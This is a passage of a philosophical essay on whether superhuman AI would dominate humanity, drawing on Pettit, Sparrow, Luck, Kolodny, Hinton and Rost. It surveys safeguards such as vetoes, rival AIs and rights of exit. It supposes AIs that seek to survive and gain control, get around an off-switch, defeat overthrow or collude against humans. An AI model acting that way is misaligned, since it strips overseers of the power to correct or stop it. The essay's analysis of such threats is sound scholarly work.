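Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. It is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax inspector who can take only what the law allows, under a law that citizens can challenge and change, interferes without dominating. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier wording of the arbitrariness condition, that the powerful can interfere "with impunity and at will".

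The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Pettit uses an "eyeball test" to judge how much protection people need in these choices. They have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

The test is whether people have reason to be afraid, not whether they feel afraid. A person can be timid enough to fear a neighbour who can do nothing to him, or brave enough to defy a master who could ruin him. People can also be unfree without knowing it. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, many people doubt that the AI exists, so they don't fear it, but it still dominates them.

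### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

Minsky thought that humans would be lucky if computers kept them as pets. Sparrow replies that people should avoid needing that kind of luck. His argument, adapted from the reconstruction that Luck (2024) gives in *Freedom, AI and God*, runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not it wants to interfere.
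4. A friendly superhuman AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. People should therefore not want even a friendly superhuman AI to exist.

The fourth premise is the obvious one to attack, since a friendly AI might interfere only when this was in people's interest, and such interference might not seem arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a dictator who did this would still be a dictator, because power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can resist it when they think it is not serving them.

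A friendlier AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful in this way. But citizens of a free country must be able to stop even a government that listens to them if they remain unconvinced, by overthrowing it if necessary. A superhuman AI could presumably defeat any such attempt, so it would consult people only for as long as it wished to.

Designers might instead build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this possibility strains the theory. He thinks an AI that merely never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could act on the wish if it had one. If its design makes the wish impossible, people might keep their freedom, but he questions whether something with such limits would be a genuine agent. He also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If the designers misunderstood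 people's interests, they would make the mistake permanent.

Luck has a good answer to the point about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. Sparrow's argument is weakest against an AI that cannot turn on people. The practical doubt is harder to answer, because people would need some way to distinguish such an AI from one that hasn't turned on them yet.

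Even an AI that never used its power could affect how people lived. Sparrow expects people to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. These harms depend on people knowing about the AI's power, but people would lose their freedom whether or not they knew.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would always know the best thing to do and have no irrational impulse to do otherwise, so it would be perfectly good.

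Sparrow's answers apply to this God as well. God might interfere only for people's good, but they would have no control over the interference. God might listen to them, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Many would find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

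A committed follower of Pettit could accept this conclusion. Luck argues that they shouldn't, and describes two futures in which humanity uses a friendly AI to transform itself, grows decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, while in the second it can, and it stops the attack.

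Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, or as much as they can have while something could still overrule them for the right reasons. He draws on Anca Gheaus's argument that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy.

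The two futures show that freedom can be worth giving up, but the aliens gain the most, and humans still lose something. Sparrow himself accepts that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat rather than a promise. So he and Luck agree that a friendly AI would dominate people, and disagree mostly about whether that settles the matter. An AI could also prevent a massacre without having the final say over everything else.

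The comparison with parents is weaker, as Luck partly accepts, because children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. Parents' power also normally ends when the child grows up, and a court can take a child away from a cruel parent.

The greatest difficulty is that God is good by definition in this example. Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about someone's power: that they have it, and that they may use it. A perfectly good God gives people only the first reason, but an AI gives them both. If an AI has a 1% chance of turning against people in any given century, the chance that it stays friendly for 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

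Good behaviour would not prove that an AI was good, as the story of Consensus-1 illustrates. Building a powerful AI in the hope that it is good risks everyone's future, whereas hoping for a good God carries no risk. Luck is not especially confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. His reply shows that domination might be acceptable if the ruler's goodness were guaranteed, but nobody knows how to build an AI with that guarantee.

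### Domination and subordination

Pettit's 2026 paper answers the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argued in a 2023 book that Pettit had identified the wrong problem. For Kolodny, the main wrong is subordination, or ranking as another person's inferior. Besides unequal power, subordination requires that the stronger person use or welcome the power, or that the weaker one submit to it, for example by feeling afraid or grateful.

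Kolodny also holds that only one natural person can subordinate another. He thinks it makes little sense to rank a citizen below a state, although the citizen may rank below the officials who run it. By this standard, a company's directors could subordinate everyone else through an AI they controlled, but an AI that answered to nobody could not subordinate anyone. That seems odd if the AI gives orders and people thank it for its mercy. Kolodny had states and other organisations in mind, and a single AI that talks to people may be more like a person in this respect.

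If an AI could subordinate people, its goodwill might matter more than it does in Pettit's theory. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, which Pettit discusses, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. According to Pettit, if Torvald were entirely kind and regretted having this power, Nora would no longer be subordinate to him by Kolodny's definition. But he would still dominate her until the law changed.

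An AI that left people alone and took no pleasure in its position would resemble this kinder Torvald, unlike one that governed them, which would be using its power every day, however kindly. People who object to ranking below an AI therefore have reason to want it to do less, and those who object to domination also have reason to want it to be less powerful.

Kolodny also objects that domination would be inescapable if Pettit were right, because any group of people could in theory join forces against any individual. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that has power over someone now from the possibility that such an agent might appear. Strangers who could form a mob are dangerous in proportion to how likely they are to form one, but they do not yet dominate anyone.

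This reply also applies to AI that nobody has built. A possible superhuman AI is a risk, but it does not dominate anyone yet, and people can still act to keep it from doing so. Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to dominate, so an AI that could take control but hadn't realised it would not yet dominate anyone. This is little comfort, since a superhuman AI would probably realise it quickly.

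### AI with maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed making AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AIs would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, so developers should give them "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

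Hinton has since explained why he thinks this care could last. A mother who longs to sleep while her baby cries would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows that the baby would suffer. An AI that cared enough would likewise choose to go on caring, even if it could rewrite its own code, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), an article on his talk in Tenerife that October.

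Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct is a more detailed version of the AI that never wants to do harm, but nobody has shown how to build it. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), when asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most of these AIs would not want to lose the instinct, which leaves open what the others would do. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he said in Toronto that he expects the caring AIs to protect people from rogue ones.

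Hinton wants AI to be a mother to people instead of an assistant. Even if this worked, "control" would be too strong a word for what the baby has. Its crying changes what its mother does only because she cares, and if she stopped caring, the baby could do nothing about it. Hinton seems to accept this. People can dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother", he says (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Being unable to dismiss her fits Pettit's account of domination.

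Hinton is mainly trying to keep people alive, and he might reasonably say that babies have more urgent concerns than freedom. But babies grow up, while the people in his proposal would always depend on their AI mother. According to one of his slides in Toronto, the AI should help humans realise "their full but rather limited potential". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. If so, people would have most of their influence while they were raising it.

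### When an AI outgrows its overseers

Pettit's remedy for domination is "antipower", which *Digital Domination* describes as reciprocal power over whoever governs one's life. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his distinction between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. A safeguard against an AI should therefore still work if the AI stops caring about people.

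In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether any institution could meet such a standard. He imagines a superhuman AI with a narrow task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans can override or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He assumes it is at least trying to do its job, then judges it by six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, willingness to accept correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience if something fails.

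The AI fails four of them because of the gap in ability, not because of a particular design. Better institutions might solve two of these problems, by keeping the AI's task from growing and by not relying on a single system. The other two are that people may be unable to understand the AI's reasons and that they may be unable to contest its decisions meaningfully. Rost thinks these need new political theory.

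He explains the difficulty by comparing the AI with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of the bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a replacement. If one of these checks fails, the others can still work. With a superhuman AI, each check depends on whether the overseers can judge what it is doing, so the checks tend to fail together. Suppose each of three checks has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they are independent, but 10% if they all depend on the same ability and fail whenever it does.

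One could object that an AI nobody can understand is bound to fail Rost's requirements, because he takes them from theories about how humans should govern one another. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results when judged by the same requirements, which suggests that he did not choose them to make AI fail. Someone who cares only about outcomes might still reject some of the requirements, but would need a way to tell whether the outcomes were good.

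### Who could enforce a safeguard

The most important fact about any safeguard is who could enforce it once the AI was stronger than its overseers.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it while people can still shut the AI down | Who could enforce it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Courts and police | Only the AI, or another power as strong |
| Human veto | Whoever controls the computers and electricity | Only the AI |
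| Several rival AIs | The people who run them | The other AIs |
| Right to leave | Governments | The AI, unless people can get beyond its reach |

Legal rights are the usual remedy for domination by a state. Pettit wants laws that treat like cases alike, independent courts, and citizens who can vote and protest. The system works well enough if people who lose a decision, such as neighbours of a new prison, have good reason to blame bad luck rather than the authorities' hostility. An AI could follow fair rules like these, but if nobody could make it follow them, people's freedoms would depend on its permission rather than on rights. The chimpanzees at Alamogordo won in court because humans contested their treatment for them and a judge had authority over the agency that kept them. Humans under an AI might have no one to contest their treatment and no judge with authority over the AI.

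A veto would let people stop the AI without first proving that it had done wrong. But Rost points out that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. They would have to notice a bad decision, understand it in time and have a switch that the AI could not get around. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome, dealt with a military crisis and gave up his power after 16 days. Rost attributes the success of such grants of power to limits on the dictator's advantage, and to a society that expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superhuman AI might have no such limits, and people's disapproval might not deter it.

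People might also give up the veto themselves. As the AI kept outperforming human institutions, legislatures could hand it one new task after another, each by a proper vote, until they had little left to veto.

*The Veto Variable* raises the separate problem that people who can overrule an AI at any time and for any reason have arbitrary power over it. If the AI is the kind of being whose freedom matters, Pettit's theory would count this as domination too. One compromise would be to let people veto only the AI's power over humans and require them to give reasons. That would be fairer to the AI, but it would give a hostile AI more room to dispute whether a veto was valid.

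Having several rival AIs is a more promising safeguard once people can no longer shut AIs down, because each AI would be restrained by others about as capable as itself. Rost suggests that AIs with different goals could check one another. For this to protect people, at least one AI would have to be willing to take their side and able to stop the others. Rivalry alone does not ensure this. For example, the rival militias that fought in the Virungas shot 15 gorillas.

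Rivals can also dominate people together without a formal alliance. Pettit describes someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. The racists dominate the newcomer as a group if each knows the others would support him in mocking the newcomer or telling the newcomer to leave. AIs would dominate humans in the same way if each expected the others' support against humans. People would be safer if the AIs had lasting reasons to oppose one another's abuses, but people would have to arrange this while they still controlled the AIs' design.

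A right to leave would prevent what Pettit calls corralling, in which a state keeps people inside its borders against their will. But people who can leave a country may still have no other country that will let them in. If an AI controlled the Earth, threatening to leave would give people little leverage, since the AI would not need their work or taxes.

People could escape the AI's power only by settling in a galaxy that the expansion of space later put beyond its reach. But the AI would first have to let the settlers go and not send anything with them or ahead of them.
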